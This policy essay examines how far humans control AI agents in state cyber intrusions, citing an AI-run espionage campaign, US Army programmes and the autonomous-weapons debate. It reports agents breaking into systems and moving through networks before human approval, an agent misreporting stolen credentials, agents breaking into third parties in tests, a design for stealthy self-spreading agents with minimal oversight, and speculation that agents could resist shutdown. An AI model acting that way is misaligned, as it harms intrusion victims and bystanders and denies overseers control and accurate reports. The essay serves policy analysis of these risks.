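# Human control over AI agents in state offensive cyber operations

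## What a human-control rule for AI-run intrusions would require

An offensive cyber operation is a state's intrusion into a foreign network, meaning unauthorized access to it or its computers, to spy or to cause damage. For most of the history of these operations, people did the work at the keyboard with tools that followed their instructions. States can now hand much of that work to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. A human-control rule would let states use these agents but reserve certain decisions for people. Which decisions it should reserve depends on the purpose of the operations and on who decides what during them.

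### What states do in foreign networks, and who approves it

Much of this activity is spying, in which operators read and copy data and try to leave the network as they found it. States also prepare access by entering a network, keeping a way back in and doing nothing more, so that they can disrupt it in a later crisis. In WYSO's *Defining global leadership in AI at Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, describes China doing both, with prepared access in the power, pipeline and water systems of the United States and of countries such as Japan and Australia. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* recounts that when the US delegation condemned this practice at a UN meeting in February 2025, China's delegate asked whether Washington could promise that it had never done the same.

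An operation has an effect when it changes the target. The effects described in Devanny's *The Ethics of Offensive Cyber* (2020) range from knocking a website offline to shutting down a power grid or interfering with the centrifuges in a uranium plant. The same access can often serve all of these purposes. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews 48 propositions about cyber conflict from earlier scholars. One is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning roughly that whoever can get far enough into a system to read it has already completed most of the steps needed to damage it. The victim sees only the intrusion and may be unable to tell whether the intruder intended to spy or to attack.

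Britain has published a fairly full account of who approves its offensive cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, which joins military and intelligence staff under one command, describes the process in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Ministers approve its activities, intelligence law requires warrants for them, and each plan passes several approval stages covering feasibility, benefits and risks. The document also notes that an operation planned over a long period may need very fast decisions once it begins, so ministers and senior officials approve the operation and officers settle what comes up during it.

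In the United States, some authority to approve cyber operations has moved from the President to government departments. President Trump delegated additional authority over certain military cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. A memorandum of August 2026 goes further and lets vetted private companies disrupt foreign criminal groups with the approval of the Justice and Homeland Security departments, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. The law firm Crowell warns in *License to Hack* that the memorandum encourages automation, and that AI agents used under it may exceed the limits officials have approved.

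### An intrusion as a chain of decisions

Suppose a minister approves an operation to learn another government's position before a trade negotiation. Someone must still decide whose systems to enter. The trade ministry is the obvious target, but the company that runs its email may be easier to break into, and that company may also serve hospitals. Once inside, the operators must decide how far to go, because they may find a path from one official's mailbox to the foreign ministry or to the controls of the building's electricity supply. They must choose whether to take only the negotiating papers or every message in the mailbox, and whether to change anything, such as a figure in a draft, to cause confusion. They must also decide when to stop, including whether to leave a way back in after the negotiation ends.

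The minister in this example has given a human authorization, which is an identified person's decision, made before an action, to permit it. The authorization's approved scope is the targets, actions and period it covers. "Find out their position" sets a very loose scope because it settles none of the four decisions. Human operators fill such gaps with a shared sense of what the minister would accept, and they refer awkward cases to their superiors. Some of those cases are escalations, steps that make the operation more serious, such as moving from the mailbox to the electricity controls or from copying a document to altering it.

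An AI agent can now take over at least part of every link in this chain, though the evidence is stronger for some links than for others. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that agents that receive only a goal and make their own operative decisions are already common in civilian use. On the choice of target, Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that AI agents broke into third parties' systems without being asked to during security tests in the summer of 2026. These test failures are evidence that an agent can pick its own target, but not that any state lets it do so.

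Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, including movement inside networks and the choice of data. The article also describes small AI models that an attacker could leave on a compromised machine to sort the data and send back only what is valuable. Such an agent would decide what to take without human input, and early versions of this malware have already appeared.

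Of all the decisions in an operation, the decision to stop has the least evidence to draw on. Just Security raises the possibility that a very capable agent would resist being switched off, but this is conjecture. States have lost the ability to stop an operation even when no AI was involved. The makers of NotPetya, self-spreading malware released against Ukraine in 2017, in effect made their last decision about the operation when they released it. It went on to cause an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026).

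### Three degrees of human involvement

There are three usual ways to divide these decisions between a person and a machine. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each action, so the agent proposes to enter the email company and then waits for an answer. With a human "on the loop", the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", a person gives the agent a goal and some limits, launches it, and leaves the rest to it.

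Approval and supervision differ in what an agent does when no human responds. If the officer on duty is asleep, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while a supervised agent carries on. A Modern War Institute article, which deals mainly with physical weapons, argues for designing systems to require approval for any irreversible action, so that the action cannot happen before the responsible person authorizes it.

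Supervision can also be nominal, and Nayak and colleagues offer one way to test for this. They give a system five scores from 0 to 1, for how well the state can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time, and audit it afterwards. A system scores 0 on override if it cannot be aborted, 0.5 if the abort signal needs a channel that may fail during the operation, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort it. On time, a system scores 0 if its actions become irreversible as soon as they become visible, and 1 if hours pass in between. The total is a weighted sum, with weights that Nayak and colleagues call illustrative: 0.25 each for understanding and prediction, 0.30 for override, and 0.10 each for time and audit.

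A system can pass on its total score even if its supervisor has a perfect stop button but never has time to press it. For an operation whose most civilian-looking target is 85 percent likely to be civilian, Nayak and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.875. A system that scores 0 on time and full marks on everything else totals 0.90 and passes. They therefore also require a minimum score on each dimension, and this system would fail because it would need at least 0.85 on time. A rule that accepts supervision would likewise need to test separately whether the stop button works and whether there is time to use it.

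A single operation can combine the three degrees of control. The state in the trade example might let an agent search the ministry's mailboxes under supervision but require a person's approval before it enters any other organization. Requiring approval for every action is safest in theory, but it gives up most of the advantage of using agents, which work faster than people and on many targets at once. States will be tempted to replace it with a standing approval, one authorization given in advance for a whole class of actions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also notes that although some tools are designed to keep people involved, users increasingly leave critical decisions to the AI.

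### Limiting conduct instead of capability

A state that fears these agents might prefer a ban on all AI models that can break into networks. Such a ban would be a capability limit, like the caps on warheads in nuclear treaties. A conduct rule limits how a state uses what it has. A requirement that an official approve each target is a conduct rule, so a state could comply with it while owning the most capable agent in the world.

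One reason to regulate conduct rather than capability is that AI models gain offensive skill along with general programming skill. The group behind the 2025 campaign used a commercial coding assistant. The first model OpenAI rated "High" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk, in February 2026, was GPT-5.3-Codex, a system for writing software. A treaty that kept AI models from learning to attack networks would have to keep them from becoming good programmers. It would also limit defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it is much the same work as finding it to exploit it. Neuberger thinks AI helps defenders even more than attackers. She also told WYSO that neither the United States nor China will sign a broad treaty that freezes the technology's development.

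The other reason is the record of cyber arms control. Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity in 1998 but did not win consensus for it. A long series of UN expert and working groups followed, and their main product is a list of 11 voluntary norms from 2015. The last working group finished in July 2025 without adding to the list. In RUSI's *UN Norms*, James Lewis, a longtime analyst of these talks, explains the lack of progress. No major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and the powers have kept espionage off the agenda. Lewis reads the Russian proposal as an attempt to hold back the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind, which made Washington suspicious of every later version. The negotiators also lacked the fear that followed the Cuban missile crisis, since no cyberattack has threatened a country's existence. The usual instruments of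 arms control, such as numerical ceilings or advance notice, also seem hard to apply to software whose use depends on surprise.

Several of these obstacles also apply to conduct rules. Lewis's RUSI article describes third-party inspection as technically difficult and politically unacceptable, and this holds whether the inspector is looking for a forbidden tool or a forbidden act. The best-known conduct rule between the two largest cyber powers is the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for the benefit of their companies. On Lewis's account, it collapsed within months, partly because the two governments disagreed about which thefts served national security, and partly because Beijing could not or would not control private Chinese hackers. A rule on human control could fail in the same ways, through disputes over its key terms or through operators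 whom the state disowns.

A human-control rule has one advantage over the 2015 pledge, in that it asks states to do something many of them want to do anyway. A Lawfare article about a paper proposing "red flags" for judging state hacking campaigns predicts that policymakers will care most about the flags that concern loss of control, such as contractors who go further than their government intended. Governments want the benefits of these operations without an accidental crisis. A state that keeps its own agents under close control benefits even if its rivals do not do the same. This gives some reason to expect states to adopt the rule unilaterally, but much less reason to expect them to accept outside checks.

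### The rule and the questions it leaves open

The simplest rule would require a person to authorize the targets of an AI-run intrusion and any escalation of it. Existing proposals come close to this. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out an American and a Chinese view. Under Sisson's proposal, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, only humans could initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This covers the start of an attack and the most dangerous targets. The rule also needs to cover escalation because the proposal does not obviously apply to an agent that enters an electricity company's network to spy and later, on its own initiative,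 begins to interfere with the supply.

Governments have endorsed a vaguer principle. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). An intelligence agency that hacks into a ministry to read its email could fairly claim that this is not a major military operation.

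Turning such a sentence into a working rule requires defining what counts as a new target. If every new computer counts, officials will get more approval requests than they can handle. If "the energy sector" counts as one target, a single approval could cover a whole country's power supply. Jiang's answer begins with protected categories, including nuclear command, energy, finance and healthcare.

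The rule must also define what counts as real approval. A tired officer who accepts every proposal an agent makes has authorized each target only formally. Jiang wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control", the term for this requirement in the debate on autonomous weapons, because otherwise both could use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

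Finally, the rule would need a way for a state to show that it complies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. Even a willing state would have difficulty proving compliance, because an intrusion that an official approved and one that an agent began by itself can look identical to the victim. The proof has to come from the intruder's own records, which also reveal the networks it has entered.

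## How much people decide in agent-run operations today

Little is public about what states do with AI agents in foreign networks, and most of what is public comes from the United States. But the fullest account describes a Chinese campaign that an American company discovered because the hackers were using its product.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding assistant. The company's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation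 and closing accounts.

The report estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. A shorter announcement from Anthropic adds that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. Neither document lists these points, but the report's description of each stage roughly shows who decided what.

| Decision | Who made it, on Anthropic's account |
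|---|---|
| Which organizations to enter | The operators, who gave the system each target |
| Where a target's network was weak | The agent |
| Whether to break in | A person, after reading the agent's findings |
| Whether to use stolen passwords to go further | A person approved this, at least for especially sensitive systems; the agent worked out what each password opened |
| Which information was valuable | The agent |
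| What to take and keep | A person approved the final selection |
| Whether to leave a way back in | The agent, in the one example that covers it |

On this account, the campaign came fairly close to complying with a rule that reserves decisions about targets and escalation for people, although Anthropic presents it as the first large cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Both descriptions can be right because the 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of the work, and the rule covers only a few decisions. A state could therefore automate nearly all of the work and still comply.

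The approvals were quick. In one of the report's worked examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, a theft from a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People supplied about 1 to 14 percent of the working time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort overall, a figure that presumably also counts choosing targets and building the system.

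Some approvals also came late. The agent had tested the weakness against the target's systems before a person approved the break-in. In the database example, the agent had created an account for regaining access later and downloaded the complete results before anyone reviewed its work. If the data had reached the attackers' own machines by then, the reviewer was deciding only what to keep. No one had authorized taking the data unless the operators had given a broader approval at the start.

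The report is less clear about how freely the agent moved once it was inside. According to the overview, a person authorized the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems. According to the detailed account, the agent tried the passwords across the network by itself, and people only reviewed them and approved access to particularly sensitive systems. If the detailed account is right, the agent entered ordinary systems within each organization on its own judgment.

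The agent's reports were unreliable, which gave the operators a practical reason to stay involved. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The human decisions in this campaign may therefore reflect the model's weakness more than any policy of the Chinese state, in which case better models would remove the reason for them.

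There are reasons to doubt the numbers. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent, and it infers the agent's independence largely from the volume and speed of requests. The day after publication, it corrected the speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The report names no victims and gives no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sells Claude, and the report argues that the abilities the hackers exploited make it crucial for defense.

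The company also had only a partial view of the operation. It could see what the group did with Claude, but not what it did with other tools or whether an official approved the list of targets at a meeting. Evidence in the report suggests the group later handed its access to other teams, whose instructions are unknown. One Just Security article suggests reading the campaign as a state trying out autonomous tools piecemeal, which would make it a poor guide to settled Chinese practice.

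A second case linked to China is much less well documented. Taiwan announced in August 2026 that it had suffered an "abnormal" AI-assisted attack, which it called the first of its kind, and groups linked to China were suspected. According to Just Security's summary of an analysis by Dream, an Israeli AI company, agents took part from the first survey of government systems through to the theft of data. The attack then moved on to the government's IT suppliers. A human-control rule would require a person to choose new targets like these, but it is unclear from the summary whether a person did.

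### The US Army's agent workforce

The most explicit claim of human control comes from US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, about ten people who build and train AI agents. *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (DefenseScoop, August 2026) reported that the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Defense Department's own network for intruders every day. Each agent does the job of a human specialist, such as a data engineer or an analyst who looks for ways into a system, and is trained to the same standard.

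The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference on 12 October, "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," according to MeriTalk (2026). He said the command was applying agents to operating, defending and attacking networks. In August he had said that people were "in and on the loop" and that agents go on a mission "with a human watching," according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Those earlier remarks describe looser control, closer to supervision than to approval of each action.

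The working routine also points to supervision. Every team of agents checks in with a human team once a day, and the humans correct mistakes and retrain the agents. Staff review an agent's output before directing it to further work, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. People therefore seem to approve the task and let the agent choose its own moves until the next check. This may be enough on the Army's own network, where staff can often repair an error the next morning. But if an agent entered the wrong organization's network abroad, the intrusion would already have happened by then.

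Riley Ceder of Military Times reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks agents may go on to do without human intervention. Each such decision is a standing approval. The command bases these decisions mainly on performance, and plans to give agents more autonomy as they prove themselves at a task. That standard suits work like sorting logs but is a poor fit for choosing targets. The case for reserving that choice to a person is that someone must be accountable for it, however often the agent gets it right.

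Eubank said in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk on their own behalf." In October he added that none had "strayed to this point," according to DefenseScoop reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He credited a tight framework in which agents begin with basic permissions, like new human operators, and train in a closed environment. He also asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time." The command therefore expects to relax these limits, and the agents' speed gives it a reason to. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. A reviewer who receives six months' worth of analysis every two days will probably have to sample it or trust a summary.

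There is little public information about the Army's use of agents in offensive work. Eubank lists attack among the command's missions, and some agents play the attacker in exercises that test the Army's defenses. But nearly every task that he or his colleagues describe in detail takes place on American military networks, and none of the accounts describes an agent operating inside a foreign network. His assurance about human control covers attack in principle, but there is no known case in which it has applied.

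The rapid change in the Army's expectations is easier to document. In August 2025 it was introducing GHOSTCREW, a tool for its testing teams that predicted likely lines of attack and left the final decision to people, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). By October 2026 it was about to award contracts under Project Griffin for defensive agents that act on standing approvals, responding to intruders on Army networks within limits a human operator has set beforehand. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said an operator would not "have to get on keyboard instantly."

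### ECHOTRIBBLE

An Army tender for offensive agents calls for considerably less human involvement. An article by Sam Biddle of The Intercept brought the program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, to wide attention on 19 October 2026, drawing on documents the Army had given to potential contractors. Army Cyber Command runs the program with an Army innovation center and a defense nonprofit, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the nonprofit's project page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight." A document answering contractors' questions says the program mainly serves offensive missions.

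Under this design, people would make most of their decisions before launch. Operators could give an agent initial triggers that set what to attack and where, and the command and its innovation center would write the rules of engagement, the instructions on when and how force may be used. After that, the agent would act largely alone. In a scenario that the Army showed vendors in June, an agent placed on one laptop finds other possible targets on the same network and copies itself onto them. The documents define neutralizing a target as disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The published descriptions do not make clear whether an operator or the agent would choose among these options.

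The demand for stealth leaves little room for human involvement in any case. The agents are meant to report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they make, and work even in networks with no outside connection. An agent that cannot safely send a message cannot ask for approval, and an officer who hears nothing from it can supervise little of what it does. The agents are also meant to delete themselves when they finish, so the decision to stop is made in advance, but the deletion may destroy the record of what they did. To have a person approve escalations during such a mission, the Army would have to give up some of the secrecy it wants.

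A trigger that identifies a target does not determine how an agent reaches it. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, head of the security company Abundant, who told The Intercept that an adversary may run its operations through someone else's systems, so the agent might pass through an American water utility and take that down too. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that current publicly available AI has the background knowledge to recognize an act that a sensible person would refuse. By comparison, he said, the military trusts a 19-year-old Marine corporal with live ammunition partly because the corporal has that knowledge.

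No working ECHOTRIBBLE tool is publicly known. By October 2026 the Army had cut 65 written proposals to five, and KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026), a French report that relays Gizmodo, says that the Army chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. The tender does not contradict Eubank's statement that a human was in the loop, because he was speaking about present work, but it does suggest what the command would like to do in future. The command did not reply when The Intercept asked how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. The word "minimal" is a requirement for the contractor, and later operational orders could tighten it.

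### The National Security Agency and other governments

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks, was using Mythos, one of the strongest models available. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. Most other organizations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own systems, so the NSA's use might also have been defensive.

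TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a June report by the Financial Times that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the agency to guide its use and adapt the model. According to TechSpot, it was unclear whether Mythos was part of any live campaign. A person close to the arrangement said only that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Kommersant's *FT*, a Russian summary, quotes an unnamed source close to Anthropic who defended building attacking agents by saying that adversaries would otherwise find a way to do so themselves. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

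These accounts support the view that the NSA has the model and is preparing it for offensive work. They do not mention who approves a target, or whether Mythos acts as an agent in these operations or only advises the people who run them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, which says that Mythos "could" be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks.

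Anthropic's terms of use might have set an external limit. In February 2026, according to TechSpot, the Pentagon threatened to drop the company if it kept its limits on two uses of Claude, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept them, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. It is uncertain whether a network intrusion would count as a fully autonomous weapon under these limits, but a government that can change suppliers does not have to accept a company's limits. US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations across the services, is building systems that can swap one AI model for another regardless of vendor or country of origin, its chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Army Cyber Command has deliberately avoided the large companies' leading models, citing cost and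 weak governance of AI.

The United States also plans to use AI to prepare for war. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to survey the power grids, utilities and sensitive networks of China and other adversaries, according to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *FT*. The tools would find weaknesses that the United States could use in a conflict to get further into those systems or disrupt them. People would still decide whether to attack, at least on paper, but the survey would determine which targets they could choose from in a crisis. More such projects are likely, because the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 commits the government to adopting agents for both network defense and "disruption."

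The evidence on Russia shows more about why it might want to use agents than about what it does. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became markedly cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as prepared resources ran out. Just Security uses his finding to argue that agents would ease the shortage of skilled operators that limits such campaigns. A state with that shortage would gain most from requiring the fewest human approvals. Britain's published account of ministerial approval, warrants and staged review covers cyber operations in general and dates from 2023, before any known case of an agent running most of an intrusion. It gives no basis for judging how British or Israeli services divide decisions between people and agents today.

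### Whose word the evidence rests on

The sources differ in what they could observe and why they were produced. Anthropic could see the instructions given to its model, so it could tell that somebody had approved a break-in, but not whether that person was a junior contractor or an official with authority over the operation. That difference matters under a rule that requires an identified person to authorize the target. Eubank knows who approves what, but he was reassuring an audience in the months after AI companies' agents had broken into outside organizations during tests, and nobody outside the military can check his statement. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents were written to attract engineers, and they describe what the Army wanted to buy before it had a working tool or had to approve a mission that used one.

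The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group used a commercial service that Anthropic monitored for misuse. When a state runs its own model on its own machines, no outside provider can monitor how the model is used. American practice looks better documented partly because the US Army advertises for contractors and its generals speak at trade conferences, so a lack of similar material from another government would be weak evidence about how it uses agents. None of these accounts includes an authorization, meaning an order in which a named official set the targets and limits of an operation that an agent then carried out.

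## Human control in the autonomous weapons debate and how far it fits cyber operations

Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether a person must make the decision when a weapon selects and attacks a target. The debate has produced the phrase that Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to define together, several rival wordings, and, in September 2026, a text that the United States, Russia and China all accepted. Anyone drafting a rule for AI agents in foreign networks will be tempted to borrow from this debate, although it is about killing in war, and most intrusions kill nobody and take place in peacetime.

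### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons are old. Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), pointed to landmines and warships' missile defenses in an AFP interview reproduced in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A ship's crew oversees these defenses but does not approve each shot, because an incoming missile leaves no time. Gisel is more worried about offensive weapons that seek out targets, such as loitering munitions, which can search for an enemy radar and dive onto it.

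Article 36, a British advocacy group named after a treaty provision on the review of new weapons, began calling in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They start from two cases they expect almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation. They conclude from the second case that having a person present is not enough, which is why they specify "meaningful" control. Roff and Moyes say the person needs predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and time to judge and intervene. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

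The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among diplomats. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* gives three reasons. People without technical training can understand the phrase, it is vague enough for governments with different aims to support, and it let negotiators put aside a long dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. But its vagueness also meant that governments could agree on the need for human control while disagreeing about what the person in control must do.

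The United States prefers to refer to human judgment. A 2012 Defense Department directive, which exempts cyber systems, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the setting. "Judgment" is also a weaker requirement than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing a weapon and an area for it, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does afterwards.

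Britain has argued that control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life, from design to use, and that looking only at the moment of attack misses most of it. The Netherlands once held that humans exercise control mainly when planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach too permissive because it would let a weapon that searches for targets of opportunity operate without human restraint after launch, possibly among civilians.

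For a time the negotiators combined the terms "judgment" and "control". The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the UN talks, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The difference between the two terms would matter as much for intrusions as for weapons. A general who gives an agent a list of triggers and lets it run, as the Army plans with ECHOTRIBBLE, has arguably exercised an appropriate level of judgment. It would be much harder to say the general had meaningful control over each intrusion that followed.

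### What the person is supposed to contribute

In a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to specify what makes human control "meaningful". They look at the arguments against autonomous weapons and ask what a person would have to do to answer each one, which gives the person three roles.

A person who controls an autonomous weapon acts as a fail-safe, because the weapon may otherwise violate the law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that machines can meet these requirements as well as a conscientious soldier. Systems that learn from data can make strange and possibly catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice.

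Human control also makes accountability possible. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, blame could fall on the commander, the supervisor, the manufacturer, the programmers or the lawyers who reviewed the weapon. Each can say that they played a limited part and could not foresee what the machine would do. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a court might convict nobody for an act that would be a war crime if a soldier had committed it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, also links responsibility to control.

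Finally, the person's role is to act as a moral agent. On this view, human dignity requires a being capable of moral judgment to make any decision that affects someone's life, physical integrity or property in war, even if a machine would decide equally well.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose matching the degree of control to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, instead of using one formula for all weapons. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column of the table applies each level to an intrusion.

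| Level | Who decides on a weapon's attack | A comparable intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Operators choose a network and enter it themselves |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | An agent lists possible networks and an official picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | An agent proposes to enter an email company and waits |
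| 4 | A program attacks unless a supervisor stops it | An agent enters the company while an officer watches |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals set beforehand | An agent receives a goal and decides the rest |

They set level 1 or 2 as the default and allow less human control only as an internationally agreed exception. Level 3 may be enough for a fixed military target that planners identified in advance, because people have already chosen what to attack. Level 4 may be enough for systems that defend a crewed ship or base against rockets, such as the American Phalanx. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

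Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that loitering, learned decision-making and swarming call for stricter levels of human control because they make a weapon's behavior harder to predict. An AI agent always has learned decision-making, and it may also wait inside a network for months or run as many cooperating copies. By their reasoning, agent-run intrusions belong at the strict end of the scale. In the GTG-1002 campaign, humans controlled the break-ins more closely than movement inside a network. ECHOTRIBBLE, as described in its documents, comes close to level 5. Project Griffin, whose agents would respond to intruders on the Army's own networks, is a fair counterpart to the exception for defending a ship, but the comparison would fail if an agent pursued an intruder into someone else's network.

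### Limits that apply before and after the decision

A person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, lists practical ways to control a weapon by reducing this uncertainty. The user can limit the type of target, the period and area in which the weapon operates, and the scale of its effects. The user can also limit the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out. Finally, the user can stay in contact with the weapon to supervise it and switch it off.

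The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition, combines these limits. It stays within an area that people choose, attacks objects that match set parameters, and can fly for up to nine hours. Jensen cites a description of it as a possible model for having some control without constant monitoring.

Limits on the type of target carry over well to intrusions. An agent can check whether a machine has a particular configuration or is on an approved list more exactly than a missile can recognize a radar. Article 36 calls the pattern that triggers a weapon its "target profile". Time limits carry over only if someone builds them in, because software can keep running for years, while the Harpy comes down when its fuel runs out.

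Limits on place are much harder to apply. Networks cross borders, one company's server may hold the data of many others, and an agent may reach its target through machines in uninvolved countries. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, was designed to damage only equipment with a very specific configuration, and that limit largely worked. But by 2010 researchers were finding copies on computers in many other countries. Controlling the surroundings is harder still, because an attacker cannot keep civilians off the internet.

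Staying in contact with an agent often conflicts with staying hidden. The same problem comes up in the weapons debate when drones lose their data link. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study for a member of the German parliament, treats lost links as a special case. Its criteria for effective control are understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, a working way to intervene, and clear responsibility. These are nearly the same as the five scores that Nayak and colleagues give to cyber weapons, which suggests drafters can reuse the criteria even where particular limits fail. The problem would arise more often with ECHOTRIBBLE's agents because they would avoid contact by design, whereas a jammed drone has usually lost its link by accident.

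### What governments agreed in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule. The parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2018 the group agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but it did not specify what control should involve.

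In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or a voluntary declaration. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, during which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a series of drafts. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

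The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components that work together and can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator stepping in (quoted in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A week later, In den Bosch told diplomats that the rest of the report confirms that the law of war applies, sets out prohibitions, contains measures to reduce risk and secure accountability, and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with that law (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine-made transcript).

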